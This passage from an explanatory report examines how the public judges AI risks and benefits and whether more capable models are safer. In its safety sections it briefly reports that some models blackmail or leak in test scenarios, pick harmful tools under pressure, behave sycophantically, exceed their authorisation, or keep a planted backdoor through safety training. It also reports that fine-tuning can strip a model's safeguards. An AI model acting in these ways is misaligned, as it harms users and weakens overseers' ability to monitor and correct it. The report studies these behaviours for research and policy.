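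Their second experiment is better evidence of causation. Finucane and colleagues gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about a technology, such as nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives (Slovic, 2009, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*), and then asked them to judge its risks and benefits. Telling people that a technology was highly beneficial led them to judge its risks as lower, and telling them that it was very risky led them to judge its benefits as lower. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with larger samples. They again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risks and benefits, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not change how risky they thought it was.

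Finucane and colleagues argue that feelings mislead people here, because risk and benefit probably rise together in the world. Very beneficial activities may be risky or safe, but a very risky activity with little benefit is unlikely to remain legal. They present this as a hypothesis and don't measure it. Cigarettes are one exception. They are legal, but students who rated them under time pressure in the same research gave them an average of 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.29 for benefit. Still, if the argument is broadly right, learning that a technology is very beneficial is no reason to think it safer.

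### German ratings of 71 statements about AI

The largest test of the inverse relation for AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public to rate statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for how likely, risky and useful they were, and for whether they would be good or bad overall (their "value"). A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

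They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The public's ratings of the statements averaged 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value, and the experts' averaged 19.3, 15.3 and −4.0. The next table shows some of the statements, each completing the phrase "In 10 years, AI ...".

| Statement | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Experts: value |
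|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 4.9 | 54.3 | 60.5 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 | −11.1 | 54.6 | 50.0 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 43.3 | 10.2 | −14.6 | 9.7 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 49.0 | 4.8 | −22.3 | 15.7 | 11.8 | −3.9 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 34.0 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 5.6 | 42.6 | 46.3 |
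| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 | 77.8 | −61.9 | −92.1 |

The experts' figures for single statements are rough, because only about 25 experts rated each one.

Across the 71 statements, the public's average ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.52, so people generally thought riskier developments were less useful. Ratings of value correlated more strongly with benefit (0.90) than with risk (−0.80). The correlation with benefit is so high that participants may hardly have distinguished "useful" from "positive". They also gave nearly the same answers about risk to themselves and risk to society (0.93), so Brauner and colleagues dropped the second question. We would expect these correlations if a single feeling about each statement determined most of the answers.

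But some of the inverse relation comes from the statements themselves. People don't need a heuristic to judge "is misused by criminals" or "destroys humanity" as both risky and useless. Brauner and colleagues also mention Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases can create a correlation that doesn't exist among all cases. A list of noteworthy uses of AI will include dangerous ones and useful ones but leave out most that are neither, so danger and usefulness will seem more opposed on the list than they are among all uses.

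The statements closest to capability don't fit the general pattern. The public rated AI that is ahead of humans in its abilities, AI that is more intelligent than humans, and AI that can optimise itself as both riskier and more useful than the average statement. A single feeling about superhuman capability can't easily explain why someone would see it as both.

The German public's low rating of AI that "acts according to moral concepts" is also surprising. They gave it about the average score for risk and a slightly negative one for benefit, whereas Myers and Everett's British participants generally thought a more moral OmegaAI would be less dangerous. The German respondents may have pictured machines making moral decisions on people's behalf. They also thought this development was unlikely.

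### Averages and individuals

A correlation across topics uses averages over many people, so it is weak evidence of how any one person thinks. In this made-up example, Ann and Ben rate two uses of AI from 1 to 6.

| | Surveillance: risk | Surveillance: benefit | Diagnosis: risk | Diagnosis: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

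Ann thinks surveillance is riskier than diagnosis but equally useful, while Ben thinks it is less useful but equally risky. Averaging their answers produces an inverse relation between risk and usefulness, with surveillance rated both riskier and less useful, although neither of them believes this.

In Finucane and colleagues' experiment, the correlation across students' average ratings was −0.62 without time pressure, while the average correlation within one student was −0.33. Both figures cover the same 21 items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, the two most extreme. Averaging over people removes much of the individual disagreement and noise, which is why the correlation was stronger in the average ratings than within a typical student's.

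Both German papers report a correlation across people, between each person's average risk rating and average benefit rating. For the public it was −0.64, so people who thought AI riskier overall also tended to think it less useful overall. This too could hold even if each person saw the riskier uses as the more useful ones. Neither paper reports the correlation within individuals, but the data are public, and 15 statements from each of 1,100 people are enough to estimate the typical correlation within one person quite precisely.

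Some of the −0.64 could come from careless answers. The 2024 paper describes the risk scale as running from low to high and the benefit scale from useful to useless. If participants saw the scales laid out that way, anyone who tended to click towards the right would have seemed to find AI both risky and useless. The 2025 paper describes the benefit scale as running the other way, so it isn't clear whether this was a problem.

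The comparison with experts also depends on whether one looks across people or across topics. Each weight in the table below is the change in value that goes with a rise in risk or benefit when the other is held constant.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of risk and benefit, across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk, across people | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit, across people | 0.70 | 0.62 |
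| Correlation of risk and benefit, across topics | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Weight of risk, across topics | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Weight of benefit, across topics | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In the comparison across people, benefit had about twice the weight of risk for the public and about three times for the experts, and Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. In the comparison across topics, however, the two groups gave risk almost the same weight, and the experts differed mainly in giving more weight to benefit. These figures therefore offer little support for the claim that experts care less about risk when they evaluate a particular use of AI.

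Experts and the public differ most clearly in how strongly their views of AI's risks correlate with their views of its benefits. Overall views of risk account for about 9% of the variation in views of benefit among experts, compared with 41% among the public. Experts may rely less on a general feeling about AI because they know more about it, which would fit the affect heuristic. But most of the experts were academics in Germany whom the researchers had contacted through their own networks or from lists of authors and conference speakers. People who have chosen to work on AI may also have less varied feelings about it than the public.

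### One ability for every task

People may also reason about AI as they would about a student. If a student solves a hard maths problem, her teacher will expect her to solve the easy ones. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT. They call doing so "performance anthropomorphism".

In their model, each agent has a single ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They also assume that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Suppose an able agent solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 80% and 15%. Someone who initially thinks the two types equally likely should revise that view after one answer as follows.

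| What she sees | Chance that the agent is able |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 80% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 32% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% |

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. They then paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of which questions ChatGPT would answer correctly, and 222 for accurate predictions about a randomly chosen person.

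Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find hard, although they thought difficulty mattered about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person. As the model implies, their expectations fell more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one. The average prediction for ChatGPT was similar to what the participants most optimistic about human ability predicted for humans, as if people saw ChatGPT as an unusually good student.

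Participants' predictions about ChatGPT were accurate on average but poor for individual questions. They expected it to get 80% of the answers right, and it got 82%. But how hard a question was for people had no relation to whether ChatGPT answered it correctly, so their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance. Their predictions about humans explained 39% of the variation in human performance. Newer systems would probably answer nearly all school questions correctly, so the exact figures are out of date, but people may still reason the same way.

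People might naturally extend this reasoning to safety. Most people find it hard to prove a theorem but easy to avoid telling a child how to make poison, so someone who sees an AI system prove theorems may assume that it can surely do the easier task too. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this, since all their tasks were mathematical. The assumption also applies better to reliability and moral competence, which are plausibly abilities, than to a system's aims.

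Assuming that an AI system has one general level of ability doesn't always make it seem safer. Someone who thinks that a system good at mathematics must be good at everything should also expect it to be good at writing malicious software, whereas someone who judges the system by her liking for it should expect less danger. A person who sees a chatbot fail at a trivial task may conclude that it couldn't help a criminal with a difficult one, but she could be badly wrong if the system's abilities are as uneven as ChatGPT's were in this test.

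Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that someone who has never seen how an AI system performs is unreasonable to expect it to do worse on tasks that are harder for humans. Developers often train AI on human writing, so the same tasks might well have turned out to be hard for both.

### Hope and fear at the same time

Most U.S. adults see AI as both risky and beneficial, though few would if they judged it by a single feeling. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison report, describes a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 85.6% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75.0% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. These figures add up to 160.6%, so at least 60% of respondents must have given both answers.

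Most of this ambivalence may be mild, because "somewhat" was the middle of the five answers. Only 48.6% chose one of the top two answers for risk and only 25.5% did for benefit, and these two groups might not overlap at all. The results are also compatible with an inverse correlation, since nearly everyone could see some risk and some benefit while those who saw more of one still tended to see less of the other.

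The differences between age groups are harder to explain by a single feeling. Among people aged 26 to 35, 52.7% chose one of the top two answers for risk and 30.5% did for benefit, both above average. Among those aged 65 and over, both figures were below average (44.1% and 20.0%). Older Americans seem to expect both less risk and less benefit from AI. In the German survey, by contrast, older people saw more risk and less benefit.

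Ambivalence also appears in China. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) analysed a representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults and distinguished several kinds of trust in automated technology. It found that people with a generally trusting stance, meaning they are ready to engage with such technology when unsure about it, perceived both more benefits and more risks in AI. It attributes this pattern, which it calls "vigilant trust", to open-minded people taking in more information about AI, including the bad news.

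The survey can't rule out that some respondents tended to agree with every statement, which would raise their scores on trust, benefit and risk alike. But that tendency can't explain why people who believed that automated systems have users' interests at heart perceived more benefits and fewer risks. This result resembles what Myers and Everett found in Britain for moral motivation and danger. People in both countries seem to feel safer with AI if they think it means well, but general trust in it may not have the same effect.

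The results of *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of AI chatbots, are a further hint that judgements of risk and benefit have partly separate sources. People who had used chatbots and people who trusted institutions more perceived more benefits, while more educated and more left-wing people perceived more risks. If one feeling determined both judgements, the same characteristics should predict both, in opposite directions. This was roughly the pattern in Germany, where people who felt readier to use AI saw more benefit and less risk. Feelings about AI as a whole may matter more when a survey covers 15 futures in ten minutes than when it asks about one use that people can picture.

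### When an inverse judgement is a mistake

It is reasonable to expect a more beneficial system to be less risky if the same property affects both benefit and risk. An AI system that misses fewer tumours is more useful to a hospital and less dangerous to its patients. Someone who thinks of risk mainly as errors is therefore right to expect the more useful system to be safer.

The risk of misuse, though, usually grows with capability. So if people hear that a system has become better at finding flaws in software and conclude that it is now less risky, they are making a mistake, unless they have also learned about a new safeguard.

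Ratings alone rarely show which kind of judgement people are making. In 2024, Brauner and colleagues described the inverse relation as a cognitive bias that makes people play down the benefits of technologies they see as risky. To show a bias, they would have needed to know how risky and useful the 71 developments will be, or to have changed what people knew about either the risks or the benefits and measured whether their judgement of the other changed. In 2025, Brauner and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the relation may reflect a wish for consistency.

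Experiments that change one piece of information, as Finucane and colleagues did, come closer to showing that people go beyond the evidence. People who hear only that a technology is useful and then lower their estimate of its risk have probably done so. But they may be assuming that engineers and regulators take more care over technologies that many people depend on, which isn't a foolish assumption.

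The affect heuristic can also lead people to count one consideration twice. Someone who dislikes AI may rate its risks as high and its benefits as low for that reason alone, and then cite both ratings as separate reasons to oppose it. An enthusiast can do the same in the other direction. The German surveys can't show how common this is, because they had no questions about the reasons behind people's ratings.

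## Whether more capable AI systems are in fact safer

More capable AI systems have done better on some safety tests and worse on others. They make fewer factual mistakes and are better at identifying what people consider right and wrong. They also contain more information that would help someone build a weapon, and they have not consistently behaved better in tests that give them an incentive to do harm.

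### One capability score and many safety tests

The best-known study of the question is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that developers could pass off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. To find out how easily this could happen, they measured how closely each of many safety tests tracks general capability, in four steps:

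1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no test would count for more just because its scores varied more.
3. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This sum became each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
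4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A higher score on a safety test always meant a safer model.

Here is a made-up case with four models and two capability tests. With only two tests, both get the same weight.

| Model | Capability test 1 | Capability test 2 | Capability score | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
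| A | 30 | 20 | −1.85 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 35 | −0.41 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 2.07 | 50 |

Ranked from lowest to highest, the models are A, B, C, D on capability and D, C, A, B on safety. The rank correlation is −0.8, so the more capable models tend to be less safe on this test.

A high positive correlation can mean that greater capability improves a safety property, or that the "safety" test really measures capability. Ren and colleagues mostly take the second view. Their capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so they regard a safety test that correlates with capability about as strongly as measuring little else. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who funds safety research, but less for judging the public's beliefs, because a person who expects a smarter system to say fewer false things is right whether the test is labeled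 safety or capability.

Reducing capability to one number seems reasonable for newer models too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. One weakness of using principal components, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is that they absorb the measurement error of individual tests, while some other methods separate it out. This could shift the correlations somewhat, but probably not enough to make a very strong one disappear.

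### The results of 2024

About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. The table shows a selection, with correlations below 0.40 counting as low.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
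| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy warrants | 0.20 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

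Using the computing power spent on training instead of the capability score gave similar figures for most tests, though the figure for MACHIAVELLI shrank to −0.32.

A safety measure's correlation with capability can depend as much on its formula as on the property it measures. Calibration error has a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, has a correlation of 0.96 because its formula also rewards accuracy. A developer could therefore report a large improvement in "calibration" just by making its model more accurate.

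The WMDP test counts correct answers about dangerous subjects as unsafe, so its strong negative result was almost guaranteed, but the result still describes a real danger. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, because the same progress that makes models more truthful also makes them more useful for attacks.

These results also suggest, tentatively, that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave may not. The two kinds of test roughly correspond to moral competence and moral motivation. Myers and Everett's participants expected both to rise with intelligence, but the results support that expectation only for competence. However, text games and a habit of agreeing with users are narrow measures of motivation, and Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction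 without measuring how each new test relates to capability.

### Follow-ups on newer models

Later studies suggest that some of these correlations held only for the models of the time. In the closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science, and later added more models to two of their three comparisons.

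| Outcome | First set of models | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Capability was associated with completing tasks but had no stable relation to safety. Both changes between the first set of models and the larger sets could be due to chance, and the larger sets include the first models, so they are not independent checks. Wang and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory.

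They also show how easily a pattern can appear in a few models. Among the first seven they tested, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (0.02). When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Someone who has used four or five chatbots and noticed that the more capable ones behave better has even less evidence.

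Comparisons across languages have a similar problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model knew the language better (correlation −0.47). But the correlation shrank to −0.03 after adjusting for each model's average and each language's average. Models were therefore no safer in languages they knew unusually well, relative to those averages. The original correlation came from other differences between models or between languages, which might include how much safety training developers do in each.

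Sycophancy seems to have decreased in at least one family of models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Gemini Pro models with its smaller Flash models on a scale where higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71), as Ren and colleagues' results would suggest. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53), and both scored better than either 2.5 model. A change in Google's training methods might explain this, but the study could not confirm that there was one.

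Capability may have no single correlation with safety, because safety does not behave like one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety tests on 134 models and found that the tests measured three separate things. One was how strictly a model refuses. Strict models did well on tests of harmful requests and badly on a test of harmless requests that look suspicious. Another, measured partly by TruthfulQA, was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

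### The work needed to make a larger model safe

A larger model could behave worse before safety training and still be easier to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 preprint by Canale, therefore measures the computing power needed to bring models of different sizes to the same standard. Canale assumes the effort needed for a given risk is *aN*^α, where *N* is the model's size and *a* and α are numbers to estimate. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size.

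In a family of open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model ten times larger needed about 11% less effort for false answers (α = −0.05). For risky attitudes expressed in the models' answers, a tenfold increase in size required about three times the effort (α = 0.48). The result for sycophancy was inconclusive.

Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training with the trigger removed the backdoor quickly, but it survived safety training without the trigger at four of the five model sizes. These models are small compared with the leading systems, about which Canale makes no claim.

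### Agreement with human moral choices

Larger models match human moral judgements more closely, at least in dilemmas about car crashes. The human judgements come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put such dilemmas to 52 models. Takemoto (2026) extended the work to 75 model versions in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*.

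The researchers estimated how much each of nine factors, such as whether the potential victims are people or pets, changes the chance of being spared. They then measured a model's distance from human judgement by squaring the differences between its nine numbers and the human ones, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, people's preference for humans over pets is about 0.6 and GPT-4's is above 0.9, so this factor adds at least 0.09 to GPT-4's sum. A model can therefore be far from human judgement even if it has the same preferences as people, because its preferences are stronger.

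In the first study, larger open models were closer to human judgement (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54). In the second, the correlation was −0.73, and the distance was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would still be 63% as far from human judgement as the smaller one.

Newer versions were not reliably closer to human judgement. When Meta updated its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to version 3.1, the distance doubled from 0.8 to 1.6. In the 2026 study, a model's release date did not help predict the distance once Takemoto accounted for its size, although nearly all the models came from the same two years. If updates generally make models more capable, this is evidence against a simple link between capability and human-like judgement.

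Being close to the average human answer is also different from being moral. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to favour fit people over unfit people and high-status people over low-status people. Claude 3 Opus leaned the other way on both, which moved it further from the average human answer, though many people would see that as a point in its favour. Takemoto notes that the measure reflects the preferences of these mostly Western participants, not a universal moral standard. The results bear mainly on moral competence, because a model only has to say what it would choose.

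### OpenAI's models of 2026

Recent reports from the AI developer OpenAI also count against the idea that the most capable models are reliably the safest. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, had become harder to monitor. Developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, partly to look for signs of bad intentions. When that reasoning is harder to monitor, developers have less evidence that the model's aims are good, though this doesn't show that its aims are worse.

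Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Developers also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents went beyond their instructions.

Two models from one company do not establish a trend, but the second case shows why people may get too favourable an impression of how safe capable models are from the products they use. If developers hold back capable models that fail safety tests, those on sale will look safer than capable models as a whole.

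### Good behaviour and deliberate training

One argument for a real link between capability and safety is that language models learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts (Heylighen, 2026, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*). Heylighen adds that a system needs values to think usefully at all, because there are far too many possible actions and consequences to search without some sense of what matters. For these reasons he rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models.

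This argument gives good reason to think that capable language models will have some grasp of human values, but weaker reason to think they will act on the right ones. Human writing includes fraud and cruelty, and a swindler also has a clear sense of what matters. Heylighen says the real challenge is to ensure that these models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned.

Another argument is that some safety training is part of making a useful product, because an assistant that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell. This training may also reduce capability less as models grow. Canale cites earlier research in which training on human feedback reduced the capability of small models but improved the test results of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. However, companies profit from safety mainly where failures hurt the buyer. A customer has much less reason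 to pay for a model that refuses to help attack somebody else.

There is good evidence that much of the good behaviour comes from deliberate training and safeguards, which counts against a real link between capability and safety. Canale cites studies in which ten harmful training examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety with little effect on its usefulness. If capability itself produced the good behaviour, it should not be possible to remove that behaviour and leave the capability nearly intact.

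A model's developer also seems to matter more than its capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Safety can also come from outside the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) only because filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models.

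Greater capability could still improve safety indirectly, if more capable models learn more from the same safety training. Canale's results on false answers are tentative evidence that they do. Even then, capability would help only where someone does the training.

Greater capability also makes each failure more harmful. If a system fails once in 1,000 tasks and does £1,000 of damage each time, the average damage is £1 per task. If its more capable successor fails only once in 5,000 tasks, but people trust it with work where each failure does £20,000 of damage, the average rises to £4 per task.

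### How competition can use up a safety gain

Better safety techniques may not make the systems in use any safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, describes a future in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and every developer learns of it, yet the systems on the market are as risky as before. Under the safety-performance trade-off model, by Robert Trager and colleagues, this could happen because developers can use the discovery to reach the old level of safety with less effort and put the effort they save into performance.

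Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a version of this idea in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, spending on safety determines the chance of a disaster, and spending on performance determines how well a developer competes. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

The following made-up case is much simpler than their model. Two developers have 100 staff each. A cautious developer assigns 75 to performance and 25 to safety, and a hasty one assigns 90 and 10. Each developer's chance of winning the market is its share of their combined performance staff. The percentage chance that the winner's system then causes a disaster is the winner's performance staff divided by its safety staff, which is 3% for a cautious winner and 9% for a hasty one. The winner gains 100 points, and a disaster takes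 200 points from each developer.

Now a breakthrough makes every safety researcher three times as effective, which cuts the two risks to 1% and 3%. The table shows the points one developer can expect.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| Hasty | Cautious | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| Cautious | Hasty | 32.9 | 41.3 |
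| Hasty | Hasty | 32.0 | 44.0 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by being cautious before the breakthrough and hasty after it. Both therefore become hasty. Their systems perform better, but the risk of disaster is still 3% despite the great advance in safety research. Each developer still expects 44 points, although each would have had 48 if both had stayed cautious.

The result depends on the numbers. If each developer would lose 600 points in a disaster, both would stay cautious after the breakthrough and the risk would fall to 1%. The intensity of the rivalry also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that compete over risky technologies and finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

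Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that models of the trade-off between safety and performance assume developers choose safety measures by how much safety each adds relative to the performance it sacrifices, which is not always true.

### Reliability, misuse and aims

The belief that more capable systems are safer has the most support when safety means reliability on a given task, but harder tasks complicate this. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next and how much is the same mistake every time. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share that varied. In several settings, larger models' errors were also more erratic than smaller models' errors. Larger models didn't necessarily make more errors, but users who give them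 longer tasks will find their failures harder to predict.

The potential for misuse rises with capability unless safeguards improve too. Some tests hide this because a model can score as safe when it is only incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests Wang and colleagues ran, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models they compared on it, and was also among the worst at graduate-level science.

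To study a model's aims, researchers need to separate what it can do from what it tends to do. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, and told them that either tool would complete the task. The safe tool then kept returning errors while pressures such as deadlines grew. Even a weak model could choose the harmful tool, so the choice did not depend on skill.

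Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, even though the warnings about their consequences were the same. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability had little to do with how often it chose the harmful tool, so capability is a poor guide to how a model will behave under pressure.

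## What people choose when polls set safety against speed

When American pollsters make people choose between safer AI and faster AI, most choose safety, usually by between three and four to one. Most Americans also say AI is developing too fast. These results show much more about what people want than about whether they believe safety and progress conflict, because pollsters generally build that conflict into the question.

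### The main polls

In late September, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, that AI in the country was developing too quickly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The largest majority for safety was in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed development.

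Other pollsters asked people to choose between two options. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the options were more safety review and faster development. Fox News asked two such questions, which Balara reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Two earlier examples are the Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), and Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025).

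| Date | US sample | Sponsor | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Sept 2026 (published on the 30th) | Adults | Quinnipiac University Poll | Support or oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
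| 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | CBS News | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | More government review of advanced models before release, or no new review requirements and help for US companies to develop AI quickly | 69% review, 19% speed |
| 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Fox News | Regulation should put protecting public interests first, or promoting innovation | 80% public interests, 19% innovation |
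| 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Fox News | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| 2025 | General public | Axios and Harris | Businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast even if they make mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |
| March 2025 | Voters | Change Research | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slow innovation, or fewer rules to promote innovation even if risk rises | 62% strict rules, 20% fewer rules |

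The results of the two-option polls are more similar than they seem. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 12% of people were unsure, and in Change Research's, 18% chose neither option, while nearly everyone in the Fox News and Axios Harris polls picked a side. Among people who picked a side, 78% chose safety in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 76% in Change Research's, 77% in Axios Harris's and about 80% in both Fox News polls. These shares are close even though the polls had different sponsors and wordings and were spread over more than a year.

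### What people mean by "too fast"

People can think AI is developing too fast for reasons other than safety. The Associated Press's story on the AP-NORC poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. In the same poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Someone who wants AI to slow down to give workers time to retrain may not think slower AI would be any safer.

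The majority for slowing down also predates most of today's AI systems. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*.

It is hard to tell whether the majority has grown since. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February 2026, YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, an answer that almost nobody gave AP-NORC. If all of them would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow, the Pew and AP-NORC results would nearly match. If half would have said "too quickly", concern about the pace fell by about seven points between February and September, despite a summer of alarming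 news about AI agents. The questions also cover different subjects. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about six in ten voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, which is a different complaint from one about its development.

The AI Policy Institute provides better evidence of change, having asked people more than once to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation. In January 2025, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In June 2026, the figures were 63% and 17%. Support for no regulation hardly changed, so the ban seems to have gained mostly from people who had been undecided. However, the June sample consisted of likely voters, and the institute may have worded the ban a little differently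 the first time.

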